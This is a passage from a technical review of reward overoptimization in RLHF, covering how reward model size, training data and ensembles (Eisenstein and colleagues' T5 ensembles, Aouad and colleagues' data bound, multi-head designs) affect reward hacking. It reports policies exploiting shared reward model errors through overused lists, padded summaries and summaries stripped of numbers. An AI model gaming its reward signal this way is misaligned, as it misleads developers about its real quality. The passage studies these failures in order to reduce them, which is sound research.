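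Raychev and colleagues give a further reason for caution. In their experiments, larger judges generally trained better policies, but accuracy on fixed examples did not determine which judge trained the best policy.

### Larger reward models that are no better

The trend in β comes from one family of models, all trained on the same data. Size is a much poorer guide among the reward models that developers have released. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models from 0.6B to 20B on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and each did poorly on at least one category of attack. The 20B model did worse in most categories than several smaller ones, including a 3B model. The models differ in training data as well as size, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show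 that differences in training can outweigh a sixfold difference in parameters.

*RM-R1* (2025) notes similar reversals in two model families, where the 7B or 8B versions beat the 20B or 27B versions on standard benchmarks. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, improved steadily from 7B to 32B. The benefit of size may therefore depend on the training method, though these benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed answers, not resistance to optimization.

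Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained 9B and 32B reward models under nearly identical conditions and used each to train a 9B policy with PPO. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, all of which have correct answers. The policy scored 50.7 before PPO.

| Answers sampled per prompt in training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
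|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model improved results by about a point with four answers per prompt and by half that with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the human preferences. If so, a larger reward model would leave more to correct on the tasks where developers most depend on human judgement. An ensemble might help with that kind of error, but they did not test one.

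*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scales the policy instead of the reward model and reaches a related conclusion. A better-designed reward and a larger policy each reduced hacking, but the best combination, at 32B, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

### A limit set by data

The finding that data and size both matter raises the question of which one sets the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on data and contains no term for model size. In their simplified model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy uses the results of M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average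 gain in true reward then satisfies

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two terms separately. For the KL distance, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K), which matches the early square-root rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The data term comes from counting the answers in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this set yields an average reward and no gain. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n.

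Aouad and colleagues also prove that one procedure comes close to this limit. It compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers to get their full ranking, then picks the highest-ranked answer that the KL budget allows. For large M and K, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random errors in the labels change the constants but not the form of the law.

The limit implies that a developer should let K grow roughly as log(pM), so doubling the data supports only 0.7 more nats of optimization. If p = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by 37%.

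The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model, so it also covers ensembles, averaged models and penalties built from the same comparisons. Under the bound's assumptions, these methods can improve a poorly fitted reward model only up to the limit set by the data, and the same is true of using a larger reward model.

This result favors data, but it cannot show that reward model size is unimportant, because one of its assumptions removes the main advantage of a large reward model. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models learn from some answers what makes others good, and a larger pretrained model probably does this better. The parameter p loosely represents the overlap between prompts, but it does not depend on the reward model.

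### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues then tested the law on real language models, where generalization does occur. A 70B gold model labeled pairs of answers from a 4B policy, and they trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on those labels. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts to raise the total from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached, so n was tuned separately for each proxy.

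For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, while curves in √M and M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The √(log M) curve also fitted the larger proxies well, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7B and 0.972 at 4B. When noise changed about a third of the labels, which was tested at 0.6B and 1.7B, the curve still fitted, but less closely, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.963. It also fitted the results of a second optimization method, which reweights the sampled answers to imitate KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

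The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. At 0.6B with clean labels, a curve in log M without the root scored 0.990, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square-root curve, and it did slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. The paper's significance tests did favor the square root for the larger proxies.

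The cap on n, which limits the search to about 8 nats, may also have affected the result. A proxy trained on more data should peak later. If some peaks lay beyond the cap, the experiment understated the gold scores at large M and made growth look slower than it is.

More importantly, R² measures how well a curve's shape fits, so a 4B proxy could reach a much higher gold score than a 0.6B one at every M and still follow the same law. The good fits show that extra data brings diminishing returns at each of the three sizes, but not how much a larger proxy adds. The experiment trained no policy and tested no remedy, so it provides no direct evidence about r.

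### Which data

Gao and colleagues' data sweep added distinct examples, and the data behind Aouad and colleagues' new law also grew by adding new prompts, so neither result assumes that all comparisons are equal. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions to separate the effect of adding prompts from that of adding examples per prompt. For a training set of a given size, using more questions with fewer solutions each produced a better reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that enlarging four public preference datasets often brought no improvement at any reward model size tested, and suggests that a dataset's composition may matter more than its scale.

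*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for the value of more data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, labeled by readers' votes. On tests with well-written but wrong, incomplete or irrelevant answers, loss fell as a power law as the training data grew. They infer that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data. On tests of subjective preference, however, neither more data nor more parameters produced a clear trend. They think this is partly because some of those tests favor longer or richer answers, while their reward models became less sensitive to style as they grew. A larger reward model could therefore be harder to fool without agreeing better with the people or models whose preferences define the test.

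Bai and colleagues' results show why the composition of the training data matters for overoptimization in particular. Their reward models became less accurate when both answers scored highly, and optimization moves the policy toward such answers. They attribute the drop in accuracy to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the training data. They tested this explanation with two 52B training runs that used the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One run used only comparisons from the original dataset. The other took a third from that dataset, a third from answers chosen by best-of-n, and a third from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run.

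Both runs used 52B models, so size can't explain the difference. A reward model of that size still had errors that comparisons with more high-scoring answers could correct. An ensemble of 52B models trained only on the original comparisons could not have made up for the missing high-scoring answers, because none of its members would have been trained on them.

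## The view that shared errors limit ensembles at every size

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same mistake, and combining their scores does not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that such mistakes persist even among models pretrained separately, so ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, had written that their conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n.

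The evidence that ensemble members share errors is good, but the evidence that those errors limit large ensembles as much as small ones is much weaker. Most of the gains that Eisenstein and colleagues measured held steady or grew between 220M and 3B parameters.

### Five pretraining runs at each size

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported poor results with ensembles of language reward models. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B). They then fine-tuned each pretrained copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. Each finetune or pretrain ensemble combined five of these. No pretraining run got through the whole dataset, so the copies differed in their training text as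 well as their seeds.

The experiments covered three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it replies to a user in conversation. Both tasks use human preference data. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model scores whether the article supports the summary. The policy was a 770M T5 model for the two summarization tasks and the small PaLM-2-XXS model for Helpfulness. Neither policy changed size, so the trends below concern only reward model size.

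Eisenstein and colleagues used two larger models as judges. They fine-tuned T5-XXL on the same preference data as the reward models and used it to score every run. They prompted PaLM-2-Large to judge without training it on those preferences, but used it only for the 3B reward models because it was expensive.

### Gains under best-of-n

The table gives the share of comparisons in which T5-XXL preferred the selected answer to one from the starting policy. Both ensembles average their members' scores.

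| Win rate over the starting policy | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best-of-64, single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| TL;DR, best-of-64, finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| TL;DR, best-of-64, pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best-of-32, single reward model | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| Helpfulness, best-of-32, finetune ensemble | 74.1% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
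| Helpfulness, best-of-32, pretrain ensemble | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

The next table, calculated from those figures, shows each ensemble's gain in percentage points and, in parentheses, the share of the single model's remaining losses that the gain removes.

| Gain over a single reward model | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, finetune ensemble | 1.5 (5%) | 2.2 (11%) | 2.0 (14%) |
| TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | 3.6 (11%) | 5.8 (28%) | 4.7 (32%) |
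| Helpfulness, finetune ensemble | 1.4 (5%) | 1.7 (7%) | 2.6 (12%) |
| Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble | 2.5 (9%) | 3.3 (14%) | 3.7 (17%) |

The share of losses removed rises with size in all four rows. It should have fallen if growth had mainly removed the errors specific to each ensemble member and left the shared ones. The result is also evidence, at least up to 3B, against the view that ensembles help little when the reward model is larger.

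However, best-of-64 is mild optimization. It can move the policy at most 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 nats at Coste and colleagues' largest n, and shared errors probably matter more when the policy moves further. The published averages also lack standard deviations, so a difference of half a point between sizes may be noise.

The best rule for combining scores also changed with size. On TL;DR, taking the minimum of the pretrain ensemble's scores beat the mean by 0.6 points at 220M, but trailed it by 0.9 at 770M and by 1.7 at 3B. On Helpfulness, the minimum trailed at every size, by 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 points. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance was a bigger problem for the smaller reward models on TL;DR, which would explain why the minimum did better at 220M. With larger reward models, taking the minimum seems to discard more good answers than bad ones.

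### Gains under reinforcement learning

The trend under PPO differs between fixed-setting and tuned gains on Helpfulness, as it does on TL;DR. The table shows the pretrain ensemble's gain on Helpfulness, which is its T5-XXL score minus the average single reward model's.

| KL penalty coefficient | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | not run | not run | 0.41 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
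| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Each at its own best coefficient | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

When each method uses its own best coefficient, the gain from ensembles is about the same with 3B reward models as with 220M ones. In the 0.025 row, the gain falls by 85% between those sizes, so that row alone would suggest that ensembles become nearly useless as reward models grow.

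As on TL;DR, a collapse at 220M explains most of the discrepancy. At a coefficient of 0.025, the single model's policy scored −0.35 and the ensemble's scored 1.22, but raising the coefficient to 0.1 lifted the single model's policy to 1.43. At 3B, the single model did best at 0.025, so choosing another coefficient from the grid could not have produced any of the ensemble's 0.23 gain. The ensemble's gain at a fixed coefficient shrinks with size largely because 0.025 was far too low for the smallest reward model and about right for the largest.

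Averaging may also act a little like a stronger KL penalty. When members disagree, their average score varies less from answer to answer than any one member's score, so the same KL coefficient has more weight relative to the reward. Part of the gain at a fixed coefficient may therefore come from regularization that a developer could get with a single reward model by raising the coefficient. Comparing runs with the coefficient tuned separately for each method removes this advantage.

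The tuned figures are also flawed because the grid of coefficients differed by size. On Helpfulness, only the 3B reward models had runs at 0.01, and one of those runs gave the ensemble its best score. Without that run, the tuned gain at 3B would be 0.23 instead of 0.33. The 770M ensemble did best at 0.025, the lowest coefficient tried at that size, so it might have scored higher with a lower one. The apparent peak at 770M could therefore be an artifact or an underestimate.

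Eisenstein and colleagues also kept the last checkpoint of each 20,000-step run. They tuned the coefficient but not the stopping point, and early stopping might have helped the single models more than the ensembles.

On Helpfulness, the pretrain ensemble's best coefficient was one grid step lower than the single model's at every size: 0.05 versus 0.1 at 220M, 0.025 versus 0.05 at 770M, and 0.01 versus 0.025 at 3B. A larger reward model and an ensemble therefore each let the developer optimize harder before quality falls, and up to 3B the two effects add up.

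The next table compares tuned gains on both preference tasks, again calculated from the published scores.

| Tuned gain over a single reward model | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, finetune ensemble | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Helpfulness, finetune ensemble | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

On TL;DR, both kinds of ensemble gain more as the reward model grows. Averaging five separately pretrained 220M models added only 0.05 to the best score, while moving to a single 770M model added 1.91. The larger model must have corrected many errors that the five small ones shared. This suggests that increasing size can reduce shared errors as well as individual ones, though not necessarily all of them.

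The finetune ensemble, which takes less compute to train, also caught up on TL;DR, where its tuned gain rose from almost nothing at 220M to level with the pretrain ensemble's at 3B. This result is for one task, with scores combined by their mean. With the median, the pretrain ensemble kept a clear lead at 3B, with a best score of 2.43 against about 2.2.

Results were less favorable on XSum/NLI, where ensembles helped only slightly and the pretrain ensemble did about as well as the finetune one. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that a reward for factual accuracy alone has a simple exploit, writing very short summaries, that every reward model allows. An ensemble gains little when its members all have the same main weakness.

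### A judge trained on the same preferences

Pretrain ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization, as measured by T5-XXL's scores. With these ensembles, quality fell under heavy optimization only when the members were 220M models. Quality fell in many cases with finetune ensembles, and it fell most with single reward models.

PaLM-2-Large's judgments also favored ensembles of 3B reward models over single ones on both tasks, and the differences under best-of-n were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But they showed more reward hacking under PPO, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge fine-tuned on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate performance.

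This weakens the evidence on size, because every trend in the tables above relies on scores from T5-XXL, which may have learned the same mistakes as the reward models from the same data. PaLM-2-Large scored reward models of only one size, so its scores cannot be used to check the trends. T5-XXL can still detect errors caused by a small model's limited capacity, but it is poorly suited to detecting bias in the preference data.

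A variance penalty cannot detect an error that all ensemble members share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing else computed from the members' scores can either. If long answers were one point worse than assumed and every member's error on them were one point higher, the scores would not change. Only evidence of quality from outside the ensemble can expose such an error, and a judge that makes the same mistake doesn't provide it.

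### Exploits that ensembling did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs of policies trained against 770M reward models, looking for patterns that had become far more common than in the preference data. They compared the pretrain ensemble, which averaged its members' rewards, with each member individually.

- On Helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
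- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the post, on average, grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries quickly became shorter and dropped numbers, which are easy to get wrong. The ensemble and all of its members showed the same pattern.

These habits also appeared in reasonably tuned runs. The TL;DR example comes from a run with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the setting that gave the 770M pretrain ensemble its highest T5-XXL score. The Helpfulness example comes from a run with a coefficient of 0.05, a stronger penalty than the one that gave that ensemble its best score. A developer who tuned the coefficient against T5-XXL would therefore have ended up with the long summaries, and probably the lists too.

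The paper attributes the failures to every ensemble member giving higher scores to answers with these habits. The lists don't fit this explanation perfectly, since only three members produced policies that overused them. When scores are averaged, a majority that scores lists much higher can outweigh the rest, so a more cautious rule for combining scores might have helped. It would not have helped with the summaries, where every member led to the same behavior.

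The proposed explanation for why ensemble members agree draws on earlier work with classifiers. In that work, ensembles estimated uncertainty well for difficult examples near the boundary between two classes, but were overconfident about examples far from the training data. Optimization pushes a policy toward such distant examples, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

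Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reward models add 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points for each extra word. For an answer that is 100 words longer, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation, as one of Eisenstein and colleagues' rules does, still leaves a bonus of 9.2 points. The mistaken bonus and the disagreement grow equally fast with length, so if the members' slopes have mean m and standard deviation s, the penalized reward rises by m − s per word. The penalty removes the incentive to write more only when s is at least as large as m, which would require the members to disagree about whether length is good at all.

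### Whether the exploits persist in larger models

These failures show that separate pretraining is not enough to prevent shared errors at 770M. They do not show whether the errors become more or less severe with size, because the outputs came from reward models of one size. The claim that shared errors limit ensembles at every size is an extrapolation from the 770M failures and from the hacking that continued at 3B, as judged by PaLM-2-Large.

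The origin of an error should affect how much it persists in larger reward models. Preferred summaries were a little longer, so a larger model that fits the labels more closely wouldn't obviously stop rewarding length. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels don't explain as simply why models rewarded lists. That error may have come from how 770M models generalize, which could change with size.

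Later work finds similar biases in stronger models. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that GPT-4, top-ranking reward models and human evaluators all strongly prefer lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also shows that a reward model can become significantly biased when less than 1% of its training data is biased, and that best-of-n then easily exploits the bias. If the labelers themselves have a bias, the error is systematic, and reward models of any size are likely to learn it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that favor length and bullet points even where these add nothing.

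The direction of a bias can change, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers that had been lengthened but were still correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewarded the extra words, while some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrected and penalized them. An ensemble of these newer models might not double the length of summaries, but its members could share the opposite error and push the policy to leave out useful detail.

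None of these three papers tests whether an ensemble removes the bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, with evaluators that differ far more than five copies of T5 do. It trained a 4B policy on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average judgement of four models from different families (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). Each evaluator judged whether the solution was correct, and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". The average gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

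This experiment extends the finding to larger and more varied evaluators, and to a task with a known right answer. But the evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself. The experiment also did not vary the evaluators' size, so it supports the claim that shared errors persist beyond T5 but does not show how they change with scale.

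Afrin and Shihab put a number on how much such overlap costs. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two. In their own audit of reward models from several families, four members were worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and random mistakes by that model look like errors that all the members share. At 7B, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in training seed.

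For an ensemble with a fixed number of members, averaging therefore removes a smaller fraction of the error variance as the reward models grow only if ρ also rises.

### Whether a partial remedy is worth its cost

A developer may reasonably reply that a remedy can be useful without eliminating reward hacking. At 3B, a finetune ensemble required no extra pretraining and gained 2.0 points over a single model on TL;DR and 2.6 on Helpfulness, which is 43% and 70% of the pretrain ensemble's gain under best-of-n. It does require four more fine-tuning runs and five scores per answer instead of one.

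Afrin and Shihab's audit also supports this reply. They used best-of-32 to select a 360M model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, scoring the answers with every possible combination of five judges. Using all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). By their published averages, that closes about a tenth of the gap between the average single judge and always picking a correct answer when one is available. The ensemble also clearly reduced how much the selected answers' scores overstated their quality. The improvement is modest and comes from one task with a very weak policy.

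Pretrain ensembles are harder to justify. Five 770M models have 3.9B parameters in total, somewhat more than one 3B model, and take roughly as much compute to pretrain and run if every model trains on the same amount of text. On TL;DR, the ensemble won 85.0% of comparisons and the single 3B model won 85.3%, so a developer might as well train the larger model. On Helpfulness, the ensemble won 79.2% and the single model 77.9%. Five 220M models did clearly worse than one 770M model on TL;DR and slightly worse on Helpfulness. An ensemble still adds some benefit for a developer who already has the largest reward model they can train.

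Some ensembles need less compute because their members share most of one network. *UMM-RM* describes earlier methods of this kind, in which the members differ only in their final scoring layers or in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring layers. Since all of these members depend on one pretrained model, they probably share at least as many errors as the members of an ordinary finetune ensemble.

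A partial remedy is dangerous mainly because it encourages harder optimization. In the Helpfulness runs, the ensemble's best setting always had a weaker KL penalty than the single model's, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. The remaining errors are the ones the ensemble's members share, so disagreement between members doesn't reveal them. A developer who adopts an ensemble and relaxes the penalty therefore needs a check from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a judge trained on different data.

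## Whether shared pretraining makes reward models err alike as they grow

Most published reward model ensembles are finetune ensembles, whose members all start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning adjusts features that this model already has. If it represents long answers and thorough answers in nearly the same way, every reward model built on it will tend to confuse the two, regardless of the fine-tuning seed, and averaging their scores will remove little of that error.

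Reward models that share pretraining could make more similar errors as they grow. A larger pretrained model has richer features and may need less adjustment to fit the same comparisons, so its fine-tuned copies might differ less than those of a small model. Finetune ensembles would then help less as reward models grow. Measurements on T5 reward models of up to 3B parameters suggest the opposite, but studies of other kinds of network suggest that larger models do become more alike.

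### What averaging can remove

Suppose that k reward models have errors of equal variance s, and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{ks+k(k-1)\rho s}{k^2}=s\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Subtracting this from s gives the amount that averaging removes:

$$s\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

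In the earlier split between common and individual errors, ρs is the common part and (1 − ρ)s is the individual part. With five members and s = 1, averaging removes 0.56 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.24 when ρ is 0.7.

An uncertainty penalty depends on the same individual part, because the expected variance among the members' scores (with the usual divisor of k − 1) is s(1 − ρ). As the members' scores converge, both remedies weaken.

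Members can stop disagreeing because their errors have shrunk or become more correlated. The table compares the two cases for five members, using invented values.

| | Starting point | Smaller errors | More correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one member, s | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, ρ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected variance among members | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Removed by averaging | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
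| Left after averaging | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The last two columns have the same disagreement and the same gain from averaging, but four times as much error remains in the column where errors are more correlated. A developer who sees only the members' scores can't tell whether their errors have shrunk or become more correlated. Smaller errors leave the ensemble less to correct, as the second view holds, whereas a rise in correlation means the ensemble is failing to correct errors that are still there.

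### Agreement among T5 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues used five pretraining runs at each T5 size to test the effect of shared pretraining directly. They recorded how often two reward models chose the same answer from the same set of samples, both when the models shared a pretraining run and when they came from separate runs. Two models choosing at random would agree 1.6% of the time on 64 samples and 3.1% of the time on 32.

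| Pairs choosing the same answer | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 64 samples, same pretraining run | 58.9% | 54.6% | 43.3% |
| TL;DR, 64 samples, separate runs | 30.3% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Helpfulness, 32 samples, same pretraining run | 54.8% | 50.6% | 46.6% |
| Helpfulness, 32 samples, separate runs | 31.8% | 32.4% | 34.5% |

Sharing a pretraining run raised agreement at every size, but by less in the larger models. The increase fell from 29 percentage points at 220M to 17 at 3B on TL;DR, and from 23 to 12 on Helpfulness. Agreement within a pretraining run also fell with each increase in size for every smaller number of samples tested. These results contradict the simple prediction, at least up to 3B.

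Agreement on choices is not the same as correlation of errors, however. Two perfect reward models always agree and have no errors to correlate, while two bad ones can agree because they make the same mistake. If Q is the variance of true quality among the sampled answers, and errors are independent of quality, the correlation between two models' scores is

$$\frac{Q+\rho s}{Q+s}=1-\frac{s(1-\rho)}{Q+s}$$

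Agreement can therefore rise because errors shrink or because they become more correlated. In the T5 experiment, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose with size, from 65.8% to 71.4% on TL;DR and from 66.7% to 69.2% on Helpfulness. If s also fell on the policy's samples and ρ stayed the same, agreement should have risen. Agreement within a pretraining run fell instead, so ρ probably fell too. Between separate runs, agreement rose slightly on Helpfulness, but better accuracy alone could explain that, so it doesn't imply a change in ρ.

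### A closer measure of shared error

In the same experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues measured this more directly by comparing how highly each reward model scored its own chosen answers with how highly the other reward models scored them. At 3B on TL;DR, with 64 samples, the average score was 2.88 from the model that chose the answers, 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from separate runs. The choosing model therefore scored its answers 0.53 points higher than the separately pretrained models did, and models from the same pretraining run shared 0.28 points, or 53%, of that excess.

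As reward models grow, those that share a pretraining run repeat a smaller share of each other's excess. On TL;DR, the share falls from 73% at 220M to 71% at the next size and 53% at 3B. On Helpfulness, with 32 samples, it falls from 64% to 52% to 41% across the same sizes. These shares are calculated from the published averages. Even at 3B, a large part of a reward model's excess comes from its pretraining run, and Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap between pairs that share a pretraining run and pairs that don't does not disappear with scale.

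These shares can also be used to predict how much of a pretrain ensemble's gain a finetune ensemble should achieve. Each model's error can be divided into a part common to all the models, a part specific to its pretraining run and a part specific to its fine-tuning seed. Averaging a finetune ensemble reduces only the last part, while averaging a pretrain ensemble reduces the last two. If the parts are independent and roughly normal, the share repeated by siblings estimates how much of the reducible error comes from pretraining. If quality also rises roughly in proportion to the error removed, the finetune ensemble's gain should be about the pretrain ensemble's gain multiplied by one minus that share.

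The table compares this prediction with the best-of-n gains in T5-XXL's average score, using ensembles that average their members' scores.

| Finetune ensemble's gain as a share of the pretrain ensemble's | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, predicted | 27% | 29% | 47% |
| TL;DR, measured | 21% | 23% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, predicted | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Helpfulness, measured | 38% | 41% | 60% |

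The prediction is within seven points in every case. This is good evidence that the correlated-error formula describes real reward model ensembles and that finetune ensembles caught up because their members' errors became less alike. The evidence is imprecise, since some of the measured gains are only a few hundredths of a point and the published averages have no error bars.

The comparison counts a mistake as quality if T5-XXL and every pretraining run share it. The total correlation between errors, measured against human judgement, could therefore be much higher than these figures and could follow a different trend.

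The learning rate may also have contributed to the differences between the fine-tuned copies. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three sizes on both tasks, and a given rate can move a large network further from its pretrained state than a small one. If that happened here, tuning the rate separately for each size might lead to a smaller fall in correlation.

Optimization also changes how much reward models agree. During PPO on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from separate pretraining runs. So ρ can change during training even when the set of reward models stays the same. Still, all members of the 770M ensemble continued to reward long summaries.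 The average correlation can fall while the members still share the particular error that the policy exploits.

### Members that share everything but the last layer

Gleave and Irving's poor results in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) came from an extreme design in which the ensemble members shared one network and differed only in their final scoring layers. According to *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), these ensembles gave better-calibrated probabilities, but their uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors on summarization tasks. A penalty based on such uncertainty would often lower the rewards of good answers and leave those of bad answers unchanged.

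Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless revived the design to save memory. They attached three scoring layers, or heads, to Meta's 1.3B OPT language model and trained the heads and the network together. They then ran PPO on a 1.3B policy, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward, and measured the result with a 6.7B gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell as usual, and using the three heads reduced the fall. A full ensemble of three separate reward models reached a similar gold score to the three heads, averaged over three seeds.

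If members that share almost everything match members that share only their starting point, the correlation between members might seem not to matter. The formula covers averaging, though, and averaging these heads would do nothing that a single reward model could not. With f(x, y) for the shared features and wᵢ for the weights of head i,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^{\top} f(x,y)=\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big)^{\top} f(x,y)$$

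The average of the heads is another head on the same network. Taking the minimum produces something new because the lowest-scoring head can differ from answer to answer. An answer then needs a good score from all three heads to earn a high reward, which limits how far the policy can exploit any feature that the heads weight differently.

The result could mean that three heads provide enough diversity to discourage exploitation, or that the three full reward models were so alike that matching them was easy. Ahmed and colleagues also trained the two designs differently, with three epochs (complete passes through the data) for each full reward model and only one for the multi-head model. They tested a single size, so the experiment can't show whether separate networks become more or less useful as reward models grow.

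Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Gleave and Irving's because their prompts were more open-ended than summarization. The two papers also tested different things. Taking the minimum score across heads can limit optimization generally even when the heads' disagreement doesn't track their errors, so a better gold score after PPO does not prove that disagreement identified bad answers. The members of Sun, Cheng and colleagues' 8B finetune ensemble disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar material, which suggests that separate networks don't guarantee useful uncertainty estimates either.

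### Why wider networks may disagree less

There is a theoretical reason to expect large networks to disagree less, even without shared pretraining. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study random-feature models, which are simplified neural networks whose inner layers keep their random starting values while only the last layer is trained. Their models have more features than training examples, so they can fit the training data perfectly.

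Under mild conditions, they prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Each member therefore differs from the infinitely wide model only by an individual deviation that averages out. Adding width reduces that deviation too. If the features are normally distributed, the variance among members is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{D-N-1}$$

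where D is the number of features per model and N the number of training examples. With D = 2N, doubling the width cuts the variance to about a third.

Dern and colleagues conclude that an ensemble and a single larger model with the same total number of parameters should perform about equally well. Their experiments with random-feature models and small neural networks on house-price data support this. The T5 results support it only partly, since five 770M reward models matched one 3B model on TL;DR, but five 220M models did clearly worse than one 770M model. Pretraining may explain the difference, because a larger pretrained model can learn features that no collection of small ones has. In the theory, extra width only reduces random variation around the same solution.

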